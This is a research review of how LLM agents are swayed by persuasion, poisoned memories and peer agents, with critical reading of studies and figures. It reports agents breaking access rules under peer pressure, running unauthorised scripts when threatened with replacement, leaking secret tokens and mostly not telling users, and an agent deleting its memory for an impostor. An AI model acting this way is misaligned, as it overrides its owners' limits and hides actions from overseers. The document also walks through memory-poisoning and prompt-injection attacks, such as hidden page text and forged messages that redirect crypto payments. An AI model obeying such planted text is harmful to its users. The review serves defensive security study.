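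Grok 4 is the exception. After reading four of the conservative works, among them Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, it changed between 59% and 70% of its actions. After researching the same four works, it changed between 10% and 27%. The rates after reading are above the ceiling for random choices, and they are the strongest evidence in the study that reading changed what an agent did. (The figures for individual works average about 32%, not the 23.3% in the main table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the per-work figures make the effect on Grok look larger, not smaller.)

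After reading, the models' stated views moved towards the politics of the text, which also suggests a real effect, since random variation would not favour that direction. Conservative works had more effect than progressive ones, probably because the models' original answers leaned progressive and had more room to move the other way.

For the conservative works that Geng and colleagues examined more closely, answers changed more as the amount of text rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens. With progressive works, answers generally changed early or not at all. These results cover only stated answers, so they don't show that longer reading would change more actions.

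### Hiding the relevant sentences

A book may change a model's answer about gun control because it contains arguments on the subject. To test this, Geng and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each sentence was to each survey topic. They then replaced the 10, 50, 100 or 200 most similar sentences with a redaction mark and had the model read the rest. In another version, the model read only those sentences. They used six works, ten topics and two models, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

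Hiding the sentences did not steadily reduce the effect. With conservative works, Grok changed 87% of its answers when 10 sentences were hidden and 90% when 200 were. With progressive works, its rate stayed between 73% and 83% until 200 sentences were hidden, when it fell to 53%. DeepSeek changed at most 28% of its answers, and it reached that rate with 200 sentences hidden.

Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than its specific information about a topic. This fits the evidence view quite well, because if a model treats a long conservative book as a sign of what kind of text it is continuing, the book should affect answers on subjects it barely mentions.

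The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. A book of 80,000 words, at 20 words a sentence, has about 4,000 sentences, so hiding 200 of them removes only 5%. The rest could contain plenty of relevant argument in different words, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure captures similarity of meaning better than relevance. When Grok read only the 200 most relevant sentences from the conservative works, it again changed 90% of its answers, as often as when it read everything except those sentences. Either part was apparently enough to change the answers, so the test doesn't show that framing caused the changes. A long book with no political content would have been a useful comparison.

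A filter that removed only the sentences about a sensitive topic would have left most of the effect on Grok in place.

### Persuasion on an unrelated subject

Geng and colleagues asked about the same subject before and after. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked whether persuading an agent on one subject changes how it works on an unrelated one, an effect they call persuasion propagation. For example, an agent might be persuaded to oppose climate geoengineering and then research ways to help a friend stop smoking.

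After the agent had stated its view on a controversial claim, they gave it one persuasive sentence of at most 28 words. The agent then had to say whether it agreed, restate the position in its own words and name one consideration it would apply if the subject came up again. These three steps resemble the small commitments that Meincke and colleagues studied, but the experiment does not test the cumulative effect of many inputs. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-nano.

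The agent then did one of five web research tasks or one of five programming tasks. In comparison runs, the agent had either no earlier conversation or a neutral one with the same number of turns, such as a request for a cookie recipe.

| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Web research: searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
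| Web research: pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Web research: domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Programming: time | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |
| Programming: size of revisions | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

In the headline result, web research took 56% longer and covered 16.3% more domains after persuasion than after the neutral conversation. Compared with no conversation at all, research after persuasion took only 15% longer, and the agent visited slightly fewer domains, a difference well within chance. The 16.3% difference arose because the neutral conversation reduced the number of domains the agent visited.

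The same pattern was stronger in programming. A neutral chat more than doubled the time the agent spent on the code, though nothing in the chat's content suggested why. The persuaded agents took about as long as those that started work immediately.

Jeong and colleagues attribute the differences to persuasion rather than to added context in general. Their design controls for the number of turns, unlike that of Geng and colleagues. But when the harmless control has a larger effect than the treatment, it is hard to know what normal behaviour is, and one neutral conversation can't represent all of them. Another neutral script might have slowed the research down instead. It is safer to conclude only that these two kinds of conversation left the agent working differently.

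The persuaded agents still differed slightly from agents that had no conversation, making about 25% more searches and visiting about 14% more pages. The variation between runs was often larger than the average itself, and with seven measures in the comparison, one or two might look significant by chance. The agent was also not very dependable. It was instructed to use at least five different websites, but on average it visited fewer than three in every condition.

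### Whether the change of mind was the cause

If a changed opinion alters the work, agents that changed their minds should behave differently from those that did not. Jeong and colleagues compared 491 web research runs in which persuasion worked with 259 in which it failed. The persuaded agents took 95 seconds and made 3.2 searches, while the unpersuaded agents took 98 seconds and made 3.0. Both groups visited about 2.4 domains. The persuasive conversation seems to have had nearly the same effect, if any, whether or not the agent accepted the argument.

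This is a serious problem for opinion tests. The text can influence later work without the stated opinion showing any trace of it.

For each combination of persuasion tactic and assigned personality, Jeong and colleagues also compared how often opinions changed with how much the later work differed from the neutral condition. They found no reliable relationship on any measure, with p-values from 0.083 to 0.854, but they warn against reading this as proof that the two are unrelated. The evidence is limited because all of the agents were similarly easy to persuade, with rates of lasting opinion change in GPT-4.1-nano ranging only from about 61% to 75% across the combinations. A comparison that included an agent that hardly ever changed its mind would be much more informative.

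In another experiment, the researchers told the agent what it believed instead of trying to persuade it. Immediately before the task, the prompt stated either that the agent believed a claim or that it did not, and that this should influence its judgments. Agents told they believed the claim made fewer searches, visited fewer pages, and performed an average of 5.9 actions on the web, compared with 7.3 both for agents told they did not believe it and for agents given a neutral prompt.

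This effect is the opposite of the one in the persuasion experiment, where agents became more active than after the neutral conversation. The content of a belief seems unlikely to explain both results. Each claim had an opposite, such as keeping or reforming university tenure, so disbelieving one is close to believing the other. Neither belief gives an agent a reason to make fewer searches about smoking. The difference may come from the wording of the instruction, since "act in a way that is consistent with this belief" is a direct order about the next task. The experiment therefore tests how agents follow odd instructions as much as it tests belief.

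A smaller follow-up used moral judgements about jumping a queue and a single research task. This time, the agents that resisted persuasion searched the most, averaging 7.2 searches, compared with 5.3 for persuaded agents and 3.9 for agents with no earlier conversation. Only 22 runs had no earlier conversation, and search counts varied widely.

Agents that did more research did not write better reports. GPT-5-mini graded the finished reports from 1 to 5 without information about which sources the agents had opened. Reports by persuaded agents scored 0.20 below those of agents with no earlier conversation, and reports by unpersuaded agents scored 0.10 below. Reports written after the neutral conversation scored 0.13 above the same baseline, although those agents had spent the least time on research. These differences are small and reported without margins of error. But the gap between persuaded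 and unpersuaded agents, which a count of searches would not show, is the study's only hint that a change of opinion might affect the quality of the report.

### Answers that do not settle

Jeong and colleagues measured susceptibility with a separate opinion test. The model gave its view, read some text, gave its view again, answered eight unrelated questions and then gave its view a final time. The eight questions were there to find out whether a change lasted once the conversation had moved on. (The paper describes them only for the opinion test, so they do not show that influence on the research or programming tasks survived such a delay.)

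After the eight questions, about three quarters of the changes produced by persuasion remained for GPT-4.1-nano, and nearly all remained for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are less impressive when compared with the control, which used no persuasion tactic. In the control, GPT-4.1-nano changed its view in 80% of runs, and the change lasted in 52%. Llama 3.1 8B changed its view in 87% of runs and almost never changed it back.

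| Model | Lasting change, no tactic | Lasting change, five tactics | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52% | 63% to 69% | +12 to +18 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33% | 42% to 46% | +9 to +13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 66% to 81% | −21 to −6 |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, is a better estimate of the effect of persuasion. The effect was modest for two models, and on Llama the arguments seem to have made changes less common. Up to 81% of Llama's opinions changed for good, but this doesn't show that it was easy to persuade, because its opinions changed more often when nobody used a tactic on it.

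Random answers can't explain rates of 80% and 87%, because independent answers to a two-way question differ at most half the time. Something in the procedure must have pushed the models away from their original view. Repeating the question may have done this. People usually ask again when they are unhappy with an answer, so a model trained on human conversation may change its answer when a question is repeated. Bard wrongly corrected its calculus answer after a similar prompt, as described earlier. If repetition does have this effect, the test causes some of the suggestibility it is meant to measure.

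Repeated questioning can also improve answers. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a 2026 summary of a paper in *Scientific Reports*, describes tests of seven models, all now old, in long conversations with a misinformed user. Four of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected all their errors when given another chance. The other three were GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

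When false statements were repeated, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All of the models were more vulnerable on obscure subjects. Anagnostidis and Bulian similarly found that Mixtral resisted wrong advice better where it already knew the material. An agent working with a company's internal systems is nearly always dealing with an obscure subject, because its training contained little or nothing about those systems.

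Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, which the researchers call reverberation. If a test questions such a model only once before and once after the repeated prompts, the change it measures depends on when the second question comes. A better test would ask at several points and report the whole sequence of answers. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, warned that someone relying on such a model for a critical decision could get either answer by chance.

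The study's results also depend heavily on interpreting the models' answers correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable model when users became argumentative, mostly because it replied with sarcasm that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. It is clear, by contrast, whether an agent has made a tool call.

### What a security team can use an opinion test for

Most real agents already have a goal, but these experiments did not test persuasion that competes with one. The agent at the border checkpoint only had to process every application, and the political texts gave it no reason to stop doing so. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, the persuasion was unrelated to the task. An attacker usually wants the agent to do something that competes with its assignment. The gradual loss of an assigned goal under such pressure is called goal drift. Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task,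 where divergence did not grow steadily, came closest to testing this, but it involved no tools or security decisions. An agent might agree with a hostile argument and still carry on with its work because the argument gives it no reason to stop. It might also drop its goal without being asked for an opinion.

Opinion tests are still useful for finding text worth testing further. If a supplier's documents reliably reverse an agent's view of whether it may share customer data, and a neutral document of the same length doesn't, the team has good reason to try those documents on the agent with its tools connected. The team can also use opinion tests to check, with little effort, whether a change lasts after the agent does some unrelated work.

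Opinion tests can't show that a text or an agent is safe. After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers and 9.9% of its actions. Some of the changed actions were probably random, but an opinion test would not have helped identify the others. The tests also can't rank agents by risk, because GPT-5 and Claude compare so differently on answers and on actions.

BioShocking also suggests that an agent can act harmfully without changing its stated opinion. An agent might correctly say, both before and after the puzzle, that it may not copy an employer's credentials, and still copy them because it did not recognize what they were.

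To make a decision about security, the team therefore has to count how often the agent takes the harmful action in the real task under three conditions: with the suspect text, with neutral text and with no added text. The cost depends mainly on how rare the action is. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% with a reasonable chance of success takes roughly 770 runs in each condition. Jeong and colleagues estimate that repeating their main experiments (210 runs for each of ten tasks, plus the opinion tests) would cost several hundred dollars. A leading model would cost more than the small, cheap one they used, but this is not a large sum for a company about to give an agent access to its email.

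## Whether the influence outlasts the conversation

Starting a new session clears an agent's context, but not the notes that many agents save and read back later. Jeong and colleagues tested whether a changed opinion survived eight unrelated questions, but only within a single conversation. Saved notes can carry text from a page into an unrelated task weeks later.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle in two steps:

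Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here τₜ is everything that happened in session t, and U is the process that updates the memory M after the session. At the start of a session, ρ selects the memories cₜ that seem relevant to the user's request xₜ and adds them to the context. Someone who controls a web page can alter only τₜ. Their text influences a later session only if U saves it and ρ selects it.

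### Four routes from one session to another

The simplest way for influence to outlast a conversation is through a saved note. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, keeps notes in plain text files, with one file for long-term memory and a log for each day. The agent's operating instructions are also in files, which the agent can edit and the framework adds to the context on every turn. In other systems, a separate program reads each conversation and selects what to save.

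Summaries are a second way for influence to persist after the conversation. OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information just before it compresses a long context, so a false statement can outlast the text that contained it. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that an attack using a planted memory still worked at a high rate after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, whether the system merged, updated or discarded old memories. Merging did more damage to the agent's ordinary work than to the attack, lowering accuracy on that work from 0.93 to 0.81. The attackers had designed the planted memory to survive, unlike ordinary memories.

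An agent can also save a link to a shared file and open it again later. Anyone who can edit the file can then change what the agent reads without altering its memory.

The last route is the retrieval of past cases. Some agents store records of completed tasks and look up similar ones when they start a new task. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes an attack called MemoryGraft, which plants false records of success. According to the paper, such agents tend to repeat the pattern of any success they retrieve. This resembles a many-shot attack, except that the examples come from the agent's own files.

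### How a false fact loses its source

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Faizan), published by the security company Forcepoint in the summer of 2026, describes a scenario in which an office assistant visits a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom of the page names a made-up company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the attacker's company.

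The statement loses its source in stages. The page's formatting hides the paragraph from human readers, but the program that extracts plain text for the model discards that formatting, so the model receives the paragraph as if it were an ordinary part of the page. The saved note then records the unknown website's claim only as a statement about the official provider. By the time the flight is cancelled, nothing in the assistant's context suggests that a stranger wrote the statement.

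Faizan calls the example a concept, and it is a vendor's threat model, not an experiment. The accompanying program contains no language model. It uses fixed rules to find the false statement, save it and repeat it, so it can't tell us how often a real agent would do any of this. The program does make one useful point by accident. Its memory file records that the statement came from an outside page and that no user confirmed it, but the vulnerable version of the assistant reads only the statement. Keeping the source in storage is therefore not enough if the agent never sees it. (Whether source labels work as a defence is a matter for the section on limits outside the model.)

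### Saving, retrieving and acting

To measure how often real models fall for this kind of attack, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested each stage separately. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of three probabilities:

p(success) = p(saved) × p(retrieved | saved) × p(acted on | retrieved)

The researchers combined 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user. Of these memories, 500 were meant to change later conversations and 200 to change later actions. An automated search had refined the planted text to get models to save it. For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the false memories and started new sessions without the original document.

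GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories aimed at actions, so the whole attack could have succeeded against it at most 7.5% of the time. In tests that combined all stages and used a separate program to manage the memory, the attacker got the intended behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations and in up to 66% of agent tasks close to the attacker's goal.

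One of the paper's main figures, 60% to 89%, has two conflicting definitions. In the abstract, it is the share of retrieved memories that led to the intended action, but in the introduction it is the share of saved memories that were retrieved. The end-to-end rates are therefore safer to use.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on the design of its memory. Yang and colleagues added one malicious text to one tool result, then had the agent do ordinary tasks in up to 60 sessions. They compared five memory systems, which store information in forms such as linked notes, extracted facts and networks of related items. All five were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Adapting the text to a particular system raised its success by about 2% to 31%.

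### False memories in cryptocurrency agents

In an earlier study, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. At the time, agents built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million.

The researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection. Their test agent received a request for a small sum in a reply on X and sent the money, first in test currency and then in real currency. They then marked outside text as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, which stopped this attack.

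An agent can ignore malicious text during a conversation and still act on it later if the text is saved to memory. In one test, researchers sent an ElizaOS agent a Discord message that contained a forged exchange followed by a harmless question. The agent answered only the question, but ElizaOS saved the whole message in a database that the agent used for every user and platform. When someone later asked the agent on X to transfer test currency, it sent the money to the attacker's address.

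A history of legitimate transactions also weakened the defence. If the owner had recently made a real transaction through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences on X blocked a malicious request. The evidence view would predict this, since a record of one transfer makes another look normal. However, the paper gives no counts for this result.

For a larger test, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on them, covering basic transfers, trading, collective votes and digital collectibles. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all now old. Each attack appeared either in a tool result or as a retrieved memory. The core text was the same, but the version in the tool result added a persuasive frame that addressed the user and model by name, while the false memory had only a neutral introduction.

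Stronger models resisted both kinds of attack better, but while prompt injection hardly ever worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time on the strongest model. Patlan and colleagues conclude that memory injection is the more powerful attack. In the benchmark, however, they put the false memory directly into the prompt, next to the user's request. The 55.1% is therefore the success rate for the last of the three stages, assuming the first two have succeeded. It is worrying that a model acts so much more readily on text presented as its own past than on text from a tool, but the figure overstates what an outsider without access to the memory could achieve.

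One version of the system prompt told the agent to get explicit confirmation from the user before any financial transaction. This reduced prompt injection considerably but helped little against the subtlest false memories, with which agents often still went ahead with the attacker's version. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a Princeton account of the study, d’Oleire Uquillas explains that an agent could ask for permission and still fill in the attacker's address as the default. A user who intended to make the transfer may approve it without checking the long address. The model could also skip the confirmation, because only the prompt required it.

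Fine-tuning worked much better than warnings in the prompt, which stopped only about 30% of attacks. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory attacks and 3,000 harmless requests. They then tested it on 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7% (two of 121), and the model did slightly better than before on the tasks without attacks.

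The starting figures are inconsistent. Patlan and colleagues also report that the untrained model completed the user's task without harmful side effects in 44.6% of attacked cases. Together with the 85.1% in which the attacker succeeded, that adds up to almost 130%, which their own definition rules out. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, though the low final rate doesn't depend on the starting figures. A bigger limitation is that they didn't test the fine-tuned model on tasks with several steps, which make up most of the benchmark and most of what agents do.

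### What Microsoft found in the wild

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already trying to plant memories in other people's AI assistants. Its researchers reviewed links to assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. The prompts told an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar, and were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons to a website probably helped the practice spread.

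Unlike in Forcepoint's scenario, the button opens the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. The assistant receives the company's words as the user's own message, so their source is lost before the model reads them.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft sells both an assistant and security software, so it has an interest in the problem and in its own protections, but the links are fairly solid evidence that real companies are trying this.

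The more serious harms were shown in tests, where researchers redirected payments from their own accounts and got agents to leak invented users' details in simulated tasks. By contrast, the companies Microsoft described wanted better publicity. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, states that memory poisoning has been demonstrated against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. A demonstration against a product on sale is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show that criminals have used the method.

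TechRadar also covers MINJA, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, without direct access to it. It reports success rates above 95% for getting records into memory and above 70% for the attack, but adds that, according to a later paper on agents for health records, the test conditions were idealized.

### Live agents with memory files

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a test that falls between a laboratory experiment and real-world use, with real software and real people but isolated machines. The test ran OpenClaw agents, using Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, for two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email, Discord accounts, memory files and unrestricted access to their own machines. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

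The setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven individual failures and did not set out to measure failure rates.

In one case, a researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash became suspicious and told the researcher to go through its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel, but Ash noticed that the account's ID number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from the new channel and accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted its memory files, changed its name and handed over administrative control.

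The earlier conversation had protected Ash because it contained the one fact that revealed the impostor, and the attack worked only once that text was gone. A new session can therefore be more dangerous than a long one, although checking the ID number against a stored record of the owner's would have exposed the impostor in either channel.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher later added special days when agents had to behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members. Inspecting the memory file would not have revealed these additions, because Ash had saved only the link. Ash removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

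When the researcher reminded Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the instructions, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Repeated attempts and better wording can explain this without any influence building up in the agent. The link gave the researcher a lasting place to make those attempts, in a document that Ash already treated as a source of rules.

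In a third case, an agent called Mira moved a file for a researcher, while another agent, Doug, refused the same request. After the two compared notes, Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. Shapira and colleagues found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have carried over to Mira's next session.

### What a reset removes

Clearing the context is an obvious response to cumulative conditioning. It removes the attacker's claims, the agent's small concessions and any false record of what the user wants. It also removes the refusals and warnings that made the agent cautious. Keeping everything in memory preserves those refusals and warnings, but also preserves whatever the attacker planted.

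An attacker who controls when a new session begins can continue a conversation that is going well and abandon one in which the agent has started refusing. Suppose an agent complies with a request 10% of the time in a new session, but only 2% of the time after it has refused once. An attacker who makes five attempts in one conversation succeeds at least once about 17% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.98⁴). With five new sessions, this rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). These numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues found that repeating a refused request gained very little, which suggests that the difference could be real.

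Resets may also be less complete than they appear. After a researcher complained about a breach of privacy, Ash deleted names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the context of the current session. Conversely, a user who closes a conversation without clearing the memory files leaves anything saved there in place.

The same episode suggests that some influence can be undone without a reset. The researcher had pressed Ash for larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server. Ash kept to this agreement for over an hour, but dropped it as soon as its owner, who had real authority over it, sent one message telling it to stay.

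A better reset would keep the warnings and discard the rest, but that requires telling the two apart. An attacker could disguise a planted instruction as a warning, for example by telling the agent that the real owner's account belongs to an impostor. Shapira and colleagues tried a similar story on the agents Doug and Mira. Both agents rejected it, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen.

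### One poisoned entry and many small ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns malicious text inserted only once. Yang and colleagues made a single insertion, and the attack on ElizaOS took one message. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one untrusted email plants a memory that stays inactive until the user brings up a sensitive subject such as their finances. Such attacks last a long time, but their effect doesn't build up through repetition. The agent eventually reads one misleading sentence, much as it would in an ordinary prompt injection.

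Where malicious text is placed seems to matter more than how often it is repeated. Patlan and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent on nine tasks and tried to make it leak the user's name, address and date of birth. In the strongest version of prompt injection, they inserted the malicious text every time the agent retrieved something from the web. In another version, they inserted it once, in the agent's history. Both attacks worked more than 80% of the time without defences. With warnings in the prompt or markers around retrieved text, the repeated injections mostly failed, while the single insertion in the history still succeeded in some runs. Nine tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

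One entry can lead to several without further action by the attacker. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original entry again, from propagation, in which later sessions write new entries with the same content. An agent that acts on a false payment rule may record the payment as a completed task, and that record then supports the rule the next time. This is the loop of concessions described earlier, spread over several sessions. Yang and colleagues excluded retrieved memories from the text saved after each session, so the content could spread only through the agent's own words and actions or new tool results. A system that saves the whole context might spread it faster.

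In an attack with many small entries, each entry would look harmless, but together they would mislead the agent. An outsider may well be able to plant such entries. When one of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* asked Doug and Mira to remember their conversations, both agents created a file for this stranger and added every later exchange to it.

Research on this kind of attack has barely begun. Yang and colleagues mention a benchmark in which filters let through records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or when something later triggered them. *MemForm* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It rearranges observations that are each valid where they occur so that together they support an action in the wrong context, and it also plants false content and fabricated evidence. Because it keeps the number of records fixed, it tests how their arrangement matters but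 can't measure whether ten small entries have more effect than two.

A test of whether more entries have more influence would have to account for chance, because each added entry gives the attacker another opportunity. If each entry independently has a 30% chance of being saved and retrieved, at least one of five gets through 83% of the time, but all five get through only 0.2% of the time. To find out whether entries reinforce one another, researchers would have to control how many are in the agent's context and keep the final request the same.

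## Whether agents influence one another by repetition

A team of agents produces repeated messages during normal work, whereas an attacker has to plant many small entries one at a time. Each agent reads what the others post, and ten agents working on the same problem can put ten versions of one claim into a shared context within minutes. If a series of inputs conditions an agent, a team is a good place to look for the effect.

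An agent in a team receives more messages, and from more senders, than an agent working alone. Ten people who have each checked a fact provide better evidence than one person who repeats it ten times. Ten copies of one model reading the same message board may be closer to the one person repeating it, because the copies are likely to make the same mistake.

### Arguments and examples in a finance team

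The security company Check Point published the most direct test in October 2026. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Check Point research engineer Laurmaa, describes an agent that had to write a report for a finance team. Its instructions barred it from a folder containing a file that the report needed. To obey the rule, the agent had to say that it was stuck and ask for help.

Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. Only the tested agent ran on a model, which Laurmaa describes as leading but doesn't name. The researchers wrote the teammates' messages themselves, so they could change one thing at a time and repeat each condition hundreds of times. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent opened the folder.

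| What the teammates did | Baseline | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that obeying cost more than a brief look | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One accepted the rule, then broke it | 33% | 48% |
| Four accepted the rule, then broke it | 44% | 74% |
| Eight accepted the rule, then broke it | 44% | 98% |

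In the last three rows, the teammates first posted that they would respect the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to do the same.

The teammates who insisted that the restriction no longer applied also claimed that several of them had already read the file. That claim was an example of rule-breaking, yet violations still fell, so the results don't show that examples influence agents while arguments don't. Either the pressure cancelled the effect of the example, or the earlier agreement with the rule made the difference.

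Laurmaa favours the second explanation. A teammate that changes its mind seems to have learned something, while one that argues for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as a source of pressure. Testing this would require teammates that opened the folder at once and never mentioned the rule, and Laurmaa reports no such condition.

The agent's replies may help explain why the arguments backfired. When a teammate said it was choosing the worse option, the agent answered that the rule was "categorical". An argument against a rule repeats the rule at the end of the context and gives the agent something to refuse, and the refusal is also added to the context. Similarly, Anagnostidis and Bulian found that advice with reasons influenced their judges less than a bare recommendation did.

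However, the agent's own statements did not always protect it. In one run, it posted that all agents had confirmed the restriction, then opened the folder on its next turn, after those teammates had changed their position. It had treated their agreement as a reason to obey, and it lost that reason when they changed position.

### Whether the reversals add up

Retrying and task division can't easily explain these results. In the reversal conditions, nobody asked the agent to open the folder, so there was no request to repeat, reword or split up. Each reversal might still give the agent a separate chance to give in, which would be a weaker version of the retry explanation.

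Let q be the probability that one reversal tips an agent that would otherwise have obeyed. The agent obeys in 56% of runs without any reversals, so with k independent reversals the violation rate would be:

1 − 0.56 × (1 − q)ᵏ

The 74% rate after four reversals implies that q is about 17%. Eight reversals should then produce violations in about 88% of runs, but Check Point observed 98%. With hundreds of runs per condition, a ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The reversals seem to have had more effect together than they would have had separately.

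This result fits the view that examples act as evidence, but it doesn't fit the exact formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which each additional example has less effect. The first four reversals multiplied the odds of a violation by 3.6, and the next four multiplied them by 17. Even if the true rate after eight reversals were 96%, the last four would have multiplied the odds by about 8.

One possible reason is that eight reversals out of ten make a majority and four don't. Laurmaa compares the result with Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often went along with a majority that was clearly wrong, but did so less when someone else dissented. If agents behave this way, the balance of opinion on the board matters more than the total amount of text. Three measurements (at zero, four and eight reversals) are too few to tell whether they do.

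The experiment varied how many teammates reversed, not how often each one reported it. In the run that Laurmaa describes, several reversals arrived in a single update. To test whether repetition alone has an effect, the researchers would have to compare eight teammates who each report one reversal with one teammate who reports the same reversal eight times.

Some evidence suggests that a single message about what peers believe can sway a model. A forum post, *Frontier models cave to peer pressure*, summarises a study from Waterloo with 22,500 trials. The researchers gave models a problem with a checkable answer and told them that other named models, which were not actually running, had already agreed on a wrong answer. According to the post, two such imaginary peers were enough to make the tested models submit the wrong answer, even after working out the right one. A forum post is a weak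 source for such a strong claim, but the study's design is useful because it separates the number of supposed peers from the number of messages.

The agent's explanations in Check Point's experiment complicate the comparison with human conformity. When the agent did explain a violation, it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. If that message was on the board in every run, it can't alone account for the rising violation rate, but the reversals may have made it more believable. When eight colleagues drop a rule after hearing that it has ended, they seem to have confirmed the news. The agent would then have drawn a wrong conclusion from evidence rather than followed the crowd. It should still have asked, because its teammates had no authority over the folder.

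### How far the result extends

Check Point adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule in roughly half of the runs. This makes an influence easier to detect, but the percentages don't apply to an agent that almost always follows or almost always breaks the rule to begin with. If the reversals multiplied the odds by the same factors for an agent that normally breaks a rule in 1% of runs, that agent would break it in about 3.5% of runs after four reversals and 39% after eight. Nobody has tested whether the same factors apply, and an agent that refuses more firmly might not be influenced at all.

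The evidence also comes from one model in one scenario. Laurmaa doesn't give exact run counts or margins of error, and the article ends by recommending a Check Point product that blocks unauthorised actions by agents. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, so one agent's violation could lead to others without an attacker.

Different models may respond very differently. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports a test by AE Studio in which nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping a token secret. A forum with 24 other agents held the solution, but to get it, an agent first had to hand over the token and run a setup script. Agents leaked the token in 15% of runs and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1-Sol refused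 every request in its 50 trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaked material.

This was an offer of a trade, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the peers' example. It also gives little support to the idea of gradual conditioning, because the models shared the keys at the first opportunity they saw, according to AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena. A threat from the researchers also had an effect. Of the agents told they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others.

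### What agents say about their peers

Check Point recorded more than 400 violations after at least one teammate had reversed. The agent never named a teammate as a reason, but it gave no reason at all in about 90% of these cases, so only around 40 explanations could have mentioned one.

Asking the agents might have produced more information, but it would not necessarily have revealed the cause. In AE Studio's test, only 8 of the 43 agents that handed over the token told their users unprompted, while all 43 admitted it when asked. An agent can check its transcript to see whether it gave away a token, but the transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done if its teammates had posted something else. Researchers can find that out only by comparing runs.

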